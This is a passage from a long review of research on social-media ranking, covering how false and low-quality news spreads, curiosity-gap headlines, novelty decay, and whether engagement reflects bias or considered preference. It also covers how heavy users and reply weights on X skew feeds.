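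To gauge how people perceived the rumors, the researchers analyzed replies using a lexicon that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions. Replies to false rumors expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions for true and false rumors was 20.5 percentage points for surprise, 10.2 for disgust and between 3.7 and 6.1 for the other four. But people who reply aren't necessarily the ones who retweet, and a reply that calls a story unbelievable may express surprise while rejecting the claim.

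Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumors were more novel than true ones and that people retweeted them more. They inferred from these findings that people are more likely to retweet novel information, but add that they cannot claim novelty causes retweets. Their novelty analysis covered only rumors that the sampled users had passed on, so it can't show how those differed from rumors the same users saw and ignored.

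Negativity may explain part of the gap. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found that false rumors on Twitter used negative language more often than true ones did, and contained more words expressing fear, disgust and surprise.

### Comparing cascades of equal size

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false news spread deeper and more broadly than true news. Depth is the number of retweet steps from the original tweet, and breadth is the largest number of users at any one step. True stories never got beyond a depth of 10, while some false ones reached 19. This seemed to show that false news spreads in a distinctive way, through long chains from person to person.

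Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, pointed out that large cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they contain. When they resampled the data so that the true and false cascades had identical sizes, the structural differences almost entirely disappeared. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* explains that a false story was more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but that the stories that did reach 100 people spread in much the same pattern, whether true or false. When Juul and Ugander applied the same method to petitions, videos, pictures and news, the cascades still differed in shape.

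The remaining difference is in infectiousness, the average number of further people who catch a story from each person who spreads it. In simulations of two standard contagion models, shown in Juul's slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, raising infectiousness made large cascades more common but did not change the mix of shapes among cascades of the same size. The Twitter data are consistent with true and false stories spreading by similar processes, with false ones being more infectious.

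A small difference in how readily a story spreads from person to person can produce a large difference in its reach. If each person who posts or shares a story leads to R further shares on average, and R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) people. At R = 0.90, that is 10 people. Raising R by 5%, to 0.945, increases the average to about 18. The wide gaps in reach between true and false news are therefore compatible with only a slight difference in how each person responds to them.

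The reanalysis doesn't challenge the findings that false stories reached more people and that users were more likely to retweet them, but it undermines the idea that a platform could recognize false news by how it spreads. Ugander argues that measures against long chains or accounts with huge followings would slow true news just as much. The reanalysis doesn't explain why false stories are more infectious, so it neither supports nor weakens the novelty explanation.

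The shapes of the cascades were already uncertain, because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author. Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer who had retweeted from whom, using follower lists and timing. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt the cascades under nine other sets of assumptions. They compared all ten versions on depth, breadth and a measure of person-to-person spread, and found significant differences in 122 of 135 comparisons. Size is more reliable, because measuring it only requires counting the people who took part.

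### Low-quality news on seven platforms

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, avoided the problem of which stories fact-checkers select by rating news links on the quality of their source, using combined expert ratings of 11,520 sites. They collected 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, so the results can't be due to users who link to low-quality sites having more followers or a catchier style.

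On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reshares than the same user's links to higher-quality ones. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than posts linking to the highest-quality sites. The effect of political lean varied by platform, with conservative news doing better on conservative platforms and liberal news doing better on liberal ones.

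Engagement-based ranking can't fully explain why lower-quality links got more engagement, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, where posts appear in chronological order. On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but quality's relationship with views was only a fifth as strong as its relationship with engagement.

The 7% figure isn't directly comparable to the 70% for false rumors, because low-quality sites also publish accurate stories and Mosleh and colleagues measured the amount of engagement rather than the likelihood of a retweet. High-quality news was far more common and got much more engagement in total.

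The result came more from the weak performance of well-known outlets, such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, than from unusual success by low-quality ones. Paywalls didn't account for it. Novelty might explain it if readers had often already seen the well-known outlets' stories. Mosleh and colleagues mention novelty as a possible reason, along with negative and moralizing content, but didn't measure any of the three.

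### Randomized tests of curiosity

None of these studies randomly varied novelty. The closest experiments concern "curiosity gap" headlines, which withhold information so that people will click to learn it. Psychologists use the term "information gap" for the awareness of not knowing something one would like to know. In laboratory studies using trivia questions, people were most curious about an answer when they were about 50% confident that they knew it, and less curious when they had no idea or were nearly certain.

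*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier headline experiments with conflicting results: three found that curiosity headlines reduced interest, two found that they increased it, and four found no clear effect. The researchers suspected that both very vague and very specific headlines lose readers. To test this, they used 8,977 sets of randomized headlines from the Upworthy archive and scored each headline's concreteness by averaging ratings of its words on a five-point scale, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62.

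Their model estimates the effect of making a headline more concrete as

effect = 0.168 − 0.058m

where m is the average concreteness of the headlines in the test, and the effect is the change in the log-odds of a click when a headline's concreteness rises by two standard deviations. The effect is positive when m is below about 2.9 and negative above it. In the vaguest test, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In the most concrete test, the less concrete headline wins by 1.17% to 1.06%. Greater concreteness significantly reduced clicks in the range that covers about half of the tests, and significantly increased them in the range that covers only 9%.

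Upworthy's visitors may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do, since the site was famous for them. Scacco and Muddiman (2019), in *The curiosity effect*, found that readers of nine local newspaper websites preferred headlines that summarized the story. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, found that headline features recommended by earlier research and by the industry affected clicks in Upworthy's tests, but not always in the expected direction.

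The experiments are evidence that readers share a curiosity about missing information, within limits. They don't show that novelty attracts clicks, because nobody recorded what the readers had seen before. A ranking model trained on these clicks would learn to favor moderate vagueness rather than maximum vagueness.

The timing of the answer also matters. In the experiments in *Urges now, interests later*, 702 people chose between answers to questions they felt an urge to resolve and answers to questions that interested them. The urgent questions appealed more when people were choosing for the present. A click usually brings an immediate answer, so clicks may favor sensational material more than a choice about what to read next week would.

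### Novelty as a moving target

Novelty wears off as people see more of the same thing. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied this among a million users of Digg, a site where people voted for news stories. They modeled the number of votes for a story as

Nₜ = (1 + rₜXₜ)Nₜ₋₁

Nₜ is the number of votes at time t, Xₜ is a random growth rate and rₜ is a novelty factor that starts at 1 and falls toward 0. If X is 0.2, a fresh story (r = 1) with 100 votes gains 20 in the next period. When r has fallen to 0.1, a story with 100 votes gains only 2. According to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), this decline had a characteristic time of about one hour.

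Some of the decline may have nothing to do with novelty. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2012), in *Why does attention to web articles fall with time?*, argue that attention falls because an article's link moves down the front page and then off it. Wu and Huberman also recognized that stories lose visibility as they age, so the one-hour figure does not measure only how quickly people get bored.

If novelty does fade, the best choice of content depends on what people have already seen. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) presents a model in which an item becomes less rewarding each time it is shown and recovers when it is rested. Suppose topic A is worth 1.0 to a user when fresh and topic B is worth 0.8. Each showing adds 1 to the user's satiation with that topic, satiation halves after every round, and each unit of it reduces the reward by 0.3. A feed that always shows A settles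 at a reward of 0.7 per round. A feed that alternates between the two settles at 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, an average of 0.8, even though B is worth less when fresh.

In the earlier model of responses, the amount of insult in a post (xⱼ) is fixed and the same for everyone. For novelty, x depends on the user and the moment as well as the post. Most people could share a stable bias (b) toward whatever is new, while the content that benefits from it changes from hour to hour. A system that only learns which topics were popular last week will keep promoting them after people have tired of them. One that also tracks what each user has seen can learn to favor a change of subject, so it never settles on one kind of content.

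A system could also respond to boredom by escalating, such as following shocking posts with more shocking ones. That would work if people who have seen many such posts need a stronger one to react as much. None of these studies tested this, and in the satiation model, switching topics is enough to relieve boredom because old topics regain their appeal.

The style of clickbait that succeeds can change, and readers' boredom with styles like Upworthy's is not the only possible cause. In 2016, Facebook began to penalize publishers whose headlines often withheld information or misled readers. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) argues that partisan, emotional headlines then became a prominent form of clickbait. The paper bases this claim on an industry analysis because, it notes, the online news market changes faster than academics can publish research on it.

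## Whether engagement shows a bias or a preference

People may click on bad news because they want to read it. If so, showing them more of it is not a mistake, and calling their response a bias only expresses disapproval of their taste. This argument relies on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, rather than stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

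Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, because survey answers may not predict behavior and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Some apparent effects of ranking also turned out to involve deliberate choice. Smitha Milli and colleagues note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that many researchers suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through their own subscriptions and links from other sites.

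### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean a common tendency to respond more to a post because it has some feature. An experiment can establish that most people have this tendency without anyone deciding whether it is good or bad. "Bias" can also mean a departure from what people would endorse if they thought about it. Calling a response biased in this sense is a judgement, and it needs a standard, such as what people say they want after reflection.

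A tilt can be a bias in one sense but not the other. Most people would rather read a clear article than a muddled one, and would defend that tilt. Someone who can't stop watching videos of car crashes, but wishes they could, departs from what they endorse even if nobody else has the same habit.

The argument about adding up signals needs only the first meaning of bias, because averaging preserves a common tilt whether or not people approve of it. The objection therefore affects whether the tilt serves users badly, but not the prediction that feeds will share it. In the earlier model of responses, an insult's effect belongs in the bias term (b·xⱼ) only if the insult adds nothing to what the post is worth to its readers. If readers enjoy insults and stand by that enjoyment, the effect belongs in the post's worth (qⱼ), but the number of clicks is the same either way.

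### One user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the host refills it, the guest may well eat those chips too. Refilling a bowl of salad would be safer.

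Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats only what the reflective self wants as the user's real preferences. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos. With probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability s. The time spent on an item could have gone to something else worth W.

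A visit therefore has an interested stretch, which lasts 1/(1 − s) items on average, followed by an overrun of p/(1 − p) items that the reflective self would rather have skipped:

items viewed = 1/(1 − s) + p/(1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − s) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5. The table shows what happens when a platform changes the content.

| Content | p | s | Items viewed | Value to the reflective self |
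|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Making the content much more moreish lengthens the visit from 10 items to 14 but cuts its value from 5 to 1. Making it interesting for longer also lengthens the visit to 14 items, but raises its value to 7. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell these changes apart.

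If p rises above about 0.83, a visit leaves the user worse off on average. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user then quits. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. The longest visits come just before the drop, when the user gains nothing from them.

Content can also become more enjoyable and harder to put down at the same time. Suppose that each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.04 to v. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero near p = 0.9, where the average visit is longest, at almost 19 items. As engagement increases, the user becomes happier up to a point and then less happy. A little gossip or conflict could improve a feed by the user's own standards, even if a lot of it would not.

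The platform in this model ignores advertising revenue and aims only to make its users happy. It still fails because it treats behavior as a direct measure of what they want. But the model shows only that engagement can mislead. It assumes that users' reflective preferences are the ones that count, and it doesn't establish whether people consume outrage or bad news on impulse, like chips, or because they want it on reflection, like salad.

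### Quick choices and deliberate ones

If impulse causes a bias, the bias should be larger when people choose quickly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this prediction on favoritism toward people of one's own race and gender. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of recommendations, each shown under a randomly assigned stranger's name that signaled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, which the researchers told them was plenty.

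Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was 1.4 points and only weakly significant. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices and used both to rank films for the same people, whose choices were in neither training set. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place for the other algorithm.

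A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less consistent result. Their choices showed no significant favoritism in either condition, and the estimated favoritism was slightly smaller for rushed choices (0.5 points) than for unhurried ones (0.8 points). But the algorithms placed own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher after training on rushed choices and 1.9 places higher after training on unhurried ones.

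Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm groups similar people and films together, which averages away some of the noise and makes a small tilt easier to detect. Ranking can also magnify the tilt. If many films have nearly the same predicted chance of being chosen, a difference of half a percentage point can move one of them several places. These effects could explain how an algorithm shows a bias that was hard to see in the raw choices, but not why the algorithm trained on rushed choices showed more of it in the second experiment. That difference may have been due to chance.

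The researchers also audited Facebook by having 662 users in the United States rate friends' posts in their News Feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Among posts a user wanted to see equally, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In a smaller group of users, friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. A study of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar gap of 1.11 places.

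The researchers detected no favoritism in Facebook's list of suggested friends. People report thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so this difference is consistent with the theory. However, the two products differ in much more than how quickly people make decisions on them. The researchers also asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, rather than how much they wanted to add them, so the two audits used different standards.

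These results support the idea that haste adds bias to the data. They concern race, gender and religion, so we can't assume that haste has the same effect on people's responses to outrage, negativity or novelty.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter covers anger and hostility directly. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and reported, for each tweet, what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

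An audit found that Twitter's ranking amplified anger by 0.47 standard deviations relative to the chronological feed, about twice as much as sadness (0.22) or anxiety (0.23).

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressing out-group animosity | 38% | 46% |
| From the user's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

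By these shares, the ranking amplified both anger and animosity by a factor of about 1.2. Most of the anger and animosity was already in the chronological feed. The conclusions were the same when GPT-4, rather than the users, labeled the tweets.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected made users feel worse about the other party (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Among political tweets, users wanted the ranked ones less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. But when non-political tweets were included, they wanted the ranked ones slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations.

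Twitter's internal experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues therefore conclude that the ranking served revealed preferences better than stated ones, particularly for politics. The conclusion is reasonable, but people spent the extra time on the whole feed, which they slightly preferred. The audit didn't record whether they engaged more with the political tweets they said they didn't want. The ranked feed also contained more tweets from political opponents, so the lower ratings may partly reflect a dislike of hearing from them rather than a dislike of anger.

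### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, with less out-group animosity.

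Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and animosity came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. These are the attacks people share most in American party politics, so the audit suggests that many users endorse at least some of their own hostility. By that standard, part of the tilt toward out-group animosity is a preference.

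People may still object to hostility in general. The audit cites a survey in which American adults said social media platforms amplify hostile content and should not. Someone can hold that view and still welcome a particular attack on the party they oppose.

The feed based on users' stated preferences could also be made more civil without satisfying those preferences any less. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer favored the reader's own side. Users had therefore accepted many hostile tweets without preferring them to civil tweets with the same score.

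These findings come from a pool of about 20 tweets per user, around half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall.

The Facebook audit reached the opposite result for race. Users wanted posts from their own racial group no more than other posts, so ranking by their answers would have reduced favoritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately favor their own political side but not their own race.

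### Asking for an ideal feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage with such posts more.

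The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out the four people who didn't have it. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. A person only had to engage with low-quality news and then give that type of post one coin or none, when an equal split would have given each post 1.25 coins.

In interviews, participants arranged up to 15 Facebook posts into a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds put more reliable sources near the top, and their order resembled the engagement ranking less than a random order did. They were about as politically varied as the engagement feed, unlike the one-sided feeds that stated preferences produced on Twitter.

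That difference may arise because participants designed feeds for fictional people instead of themselves. The researchers chose this setup so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but people may recommend a more balanced mix of news to a stranger than they would choose for themselves.

Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would if it wanted to hold people's attention. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. Following people's stated preferences can therefore fail when they lack information, even if they are sincere.

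A larger experiment tested what happens when an algorithm acts on each kind of preference. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained one algorithm to predict each rating, then randomly assigned new participants to get a recommendation from one of the two. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the algorithms recommended different articles. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

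| Outcome | Recommendation based on actual preference | Recommendation based on ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "actual" algorithm was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" one was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. People clicked more on the first kind of article and also enjoyed it more, so their clicks contained information about what they liked. The clicks didn't measure whether people thought the article had done them any good.

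However, people don't always enjoy what they click on. In the survey experiment on toxic posts, people were more curious about the comments under a hateful post than under a harmless one, even though they found the hateful post less entertaining. A click made out of that curiosity is more likely to reflect a bias in the second sense than a click on a scandal the reader enjoys.

### Doubts about stated preferences

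People often give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues argue that this didn't distort their Facebook results, because participants didn't know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. To hide favoritism, participants would also have had to keep count of how they had rated friends of each race. This argument is weaker for news quality, where the respectable answer is obvious. Someone who has just read finance tips may report feeling better off because that seems like the right thing to say.

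Even sincere answers are hard to turn into a ranking. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews uncovered wishes that users had left out of their written instructions. Users approved the additions but didn't prefer the feeds built from them. One likely reason is that the interviews identified what people wanted but not which wishes mattered most. Users may prefer a feed that follows a few important instructions to one that weights many equally.

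Stated wishes also, unsurprisingly, produce a different feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked X feeds by values that users had selected. The new order had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the old one, so the two had little in common, but this doesn't show which was closer to what people want.

More basically, people may not have a stable set of reflective wants to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, careful answers are another kind of behavior, and they too depend on the situation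 and the wording of the question.

This criticism makes it harder to treat survey answers as the truth and clicks as errors. But the two still conflict, and a platform that follows only clicks also favors one over the other. Agan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain, but they treat considered answers as a closer approximation than quick reactions.

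### Comparisons that could separate bias from preference

The most direct test would vary one feature at random and measure several responses from the same people. Researchers could add an insult to some copies of a post, record who pauses or clicks, and later ask privately whether each person wants more posts like it. Similar increases in clicks and in the desire for more such posts would suggest a preference, while an increase in clicks alone would suggest an automatic bias. The Upworthy tests varied the wording but recorded only clicks. In the Twitter audit, people reported what they wanted, but the tweets being compared differed in many ways.

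Agan and colleagues propose that platforms could use such gaps to correct their rankings. A small survey would identify the kinds of content that people click on more than they want, and the system would lower the predicted value of that content for everyone. Without a survey, platforms could use the gap between a quicker and a slower action as a rougher guide, but they would need to be careful because a slow action, such as an angry reply, isn't always a considered one.

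Researchers could also compare what people choose now with what they choose in advance. If users click on alarming headlines today but select fewer of them for next week's feed, the clicks probably reflect a passing impulse. If they select just as many, the clicks more likely reflect a preference.

Based on the two-selves model, researchers could compare how long visits last with how often people return. Suppose a platform randomly gives some users more negative news for several months. Longer but less frequent visits would suggest that the content is moreish, while longer visits that are at least as frequent would suggest that users value it. Habit complicates this test, since people may keep opening an app they wish they used less.

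Finally, users could try a feed with and without a filter for hostile posts and then decide which to keep. Unlike a survey answer, their choice would change what they see, and they would make it after experiencing both options.

All of these tests need results for individuals, because one person may welcome what another regrets. If half of users want more hostile posts than their clicks suggest and half want fewer, the average gap could be zero even though the clicks misrepresent what every user wants.

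## Heavy users and rare actions

A bias that remains after engagement is totaled may not be shared by most users, because the total counts actions rather than people, and some people act far more often than others. A strong bias among a few very active users can produce the same total as a mild bias in everyone.

### Averaging actions instead of people

Let aᵢ be the number of actions that user i takes, and bᵢ that user's tilt toward some feature, from 0 (the feature makes no difference) to 1 (the feature decides every action). The tilt in the total is

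B = Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Suppose 970 people each act once with no tilt, and 30 people each act 100 times with a full tilt. Then

B = (970 × 1 × 0 + 30 × 100 × 1) / (970 + 3,000) = 3,000 / 3,970 ≈ 0.76

The signal has a tilt of 76%, although only 3% of the people have any tilt at all.

Heavy use alone doesn't produce this gap. The formula is equivalent to B = b̄ + Cov(a, b)/ā, where b̄ is the average tilt per person (0.03 here), ā is the average number of actions (3.97), and the covariance measures how much activity and tilt rise together. If the 30 heavy users had the same average tilt as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and B would be 0.03. To show that a few people distort the total, researchers need evidence that those people respond differently as well as more often.

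Heavy users also make averaging less effective at removing noise. If each person's quirks carry over from one action to the next, averaging over the 1,000 people in the example cancels those quirks only about as well as averaging over 52 equally active people would.

Heavy users supplied 76% of the actions in the pooled record of all users. Personalization doesn't fully correct this imbalance, because a feed still relies on that record for users with little data of their own. Light users have more influence on models that also learn from posts people scroll past than they do on a raw count of actions. But people who spend longer on the app still see more posts and supply more of the training data.

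### How concentrated activity is

A platform that adds up actions is in effect sampling people by action, which gives heavy users more weight. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* compared groups of accounts that discussed a midterm election. When the researchers sampled tweets and looked up who had written them, over 65% of the accounts had posted more than 100 political tweets. In the other groups, which included a sample drawn by account, the figure was 12% or less.

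The people who post most also hold more extreme opinions than the general population, according to earlier research cited in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. Some people also seem to be habitually rude. *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, a study of millions of Reddit users, found that those who were especially toxic in partisan settings were also especially toxic in non-partisan ones. This consistency did not extend to negativity in general.

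These studies mostly concern what people write, while engagement signals also record how people react. Replies are both writing and reactions, so a small group that writes many hostile replies directly affects the signal. The argument that a small group skews the signal is weaker for clicks and viewing time, which come from nearly everyone who opens the app.

### Extreme views in a popularity ranking

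In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people with extreme views engage more than others. Participants living in the United States saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one, then said whether they would like or share it.

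In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. After clicking, about 50% of participants on the far left and 47% on the far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

In the second experiment, with 1,534 people, the order of the articles changed as participants used the list. In one version, everyone saw the same list, and a click added 1 point to an article's popularity whether or not the participant then liked or shared it. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists, each based only on that group's actions.

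Rewarding likes and shares gave people with extreme views more influence over the order. Someone who likes or shares half of the articles they click on adds an average of 51 points per click, while someone who likes or shares 35% of them adds 36. The first person therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence, a far smaller imbalance than in the example of the 30 heavy users.

| Average position in the list (1 = top) | Far-left articles | Centrist articles | Far-right articles |
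|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list, clicks only | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Left-wing participants' list | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Centrist participants' list | 5.9 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Right-wing participants' list | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Compared with the shared list, clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20% among both left-wing and right-wing participants. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. People with extreme views therefore influenced what moderates on their own side saw and read, but had no clear effect on centrists, whose list did not take them into account.

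The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes and shares at the same time, so only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. In those simulations, rewarding likes and shares made clicks more extreme even when everyone saw the same list, but personalization had a stronger effect. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of participants would imply. Each click affected what later participants saw, so the clicks weren't independent, and there were only three separate rankings for each topic and version.

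The result shows that a moderate difference in willingness to engage can change a ranking. It doesn't isolate the effect of a tiny minority, because participants' views were concentrated toward the two ends of the scale and each person clicked only once per topic. It therefore doesn't show how much a few hyperactive accounts could add. It also doesn't show whether the articles that rose were more hostile, because D'Ignazi and colleagues classified articles by the politics of the outlet.

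### Personal values and replies on X

Some actions are rare as well as concentrated. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how such actions might affect a real feed. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The sample matched the US population on ethnicity, gender and party.

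Participants also reported how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, were to them. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values that each post expressed. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in "For You".

They used a rank correlation to compare these estimates with each person's own ranking of the values. The correlation ranges from 1, if the two orders match, to −1, if one is the reverse of the other.

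| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What "For You" amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly reflected their values, but the ranking favored posts that expressed other values (the overall correlation for amplification was −0.15). The "For You" feed amplified posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. On average, participants thought the feed was closer to their values than it was.

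Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the reason. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total. A user who argues with infuriating posts could then be shown more of them, and replying to those could lead the system to keep showing them.

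This explanation is plausible, but the data on replies are limited. The 961 actions the researchers analyzed came from 149 of the 1,023 people whose viewing they recorded over 24 hours. Only 6.8% of those actions, about 65, were replies, and the correlations for replies are close to zero in both parties. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally.

The difference between the parties is harder to explain. In a replication, the correlation for amplification was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. A simpler possibility is that Democrats get a lower score just because they care less about tradition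 and rules. The study reports one amplification estimate per value, not one per party, so this could happen even if the system treats both parties alike.

The study also compared participants' own engagement with the total likes and reposts from everyone on X. The totals were less aligned with participants' values than their own engagement was, and they matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An unrepresentative group of users supplying much of the total would produce this pattern, but the study didn't identify who supplied the likes and reposts.

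### X's answer

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied publicly that the findings were out of date. Bier said that the model's reply predictions had been the largest contributor to ragebait, posts designed to anger people into replying, and that the company knew angry replies caused people to see more of it. Bier's admission supports the researchers' explanation more directly than their 65 or so replies do.

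According to Bier, X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Zvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You* quotes Bier as saying, when X introduced the change, that it was meant to show people's posts to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other) because the replies had come to feel like a battleground among strangers.

The boost appears smaller in the published code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X released in August, found that the change adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5. An original post by a mutual therefore gets a reply weight of 20, four times the normal value.

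This could reduce ragebait by moving friends' posts above strangers' provocations. It could also reduce ragebait from politicians and commentators whom a user follows, since they rarely follow the user back. But the system still ranks a stranger's post higher for the angry replies it is likely to get, and it now gives more weight to an argument between friends. Bier published no data on the drop in ragebait. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that its writer's own feed suggested otherwise, but one person's feed is weak evidence either way.

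### How weights decide which bias counts

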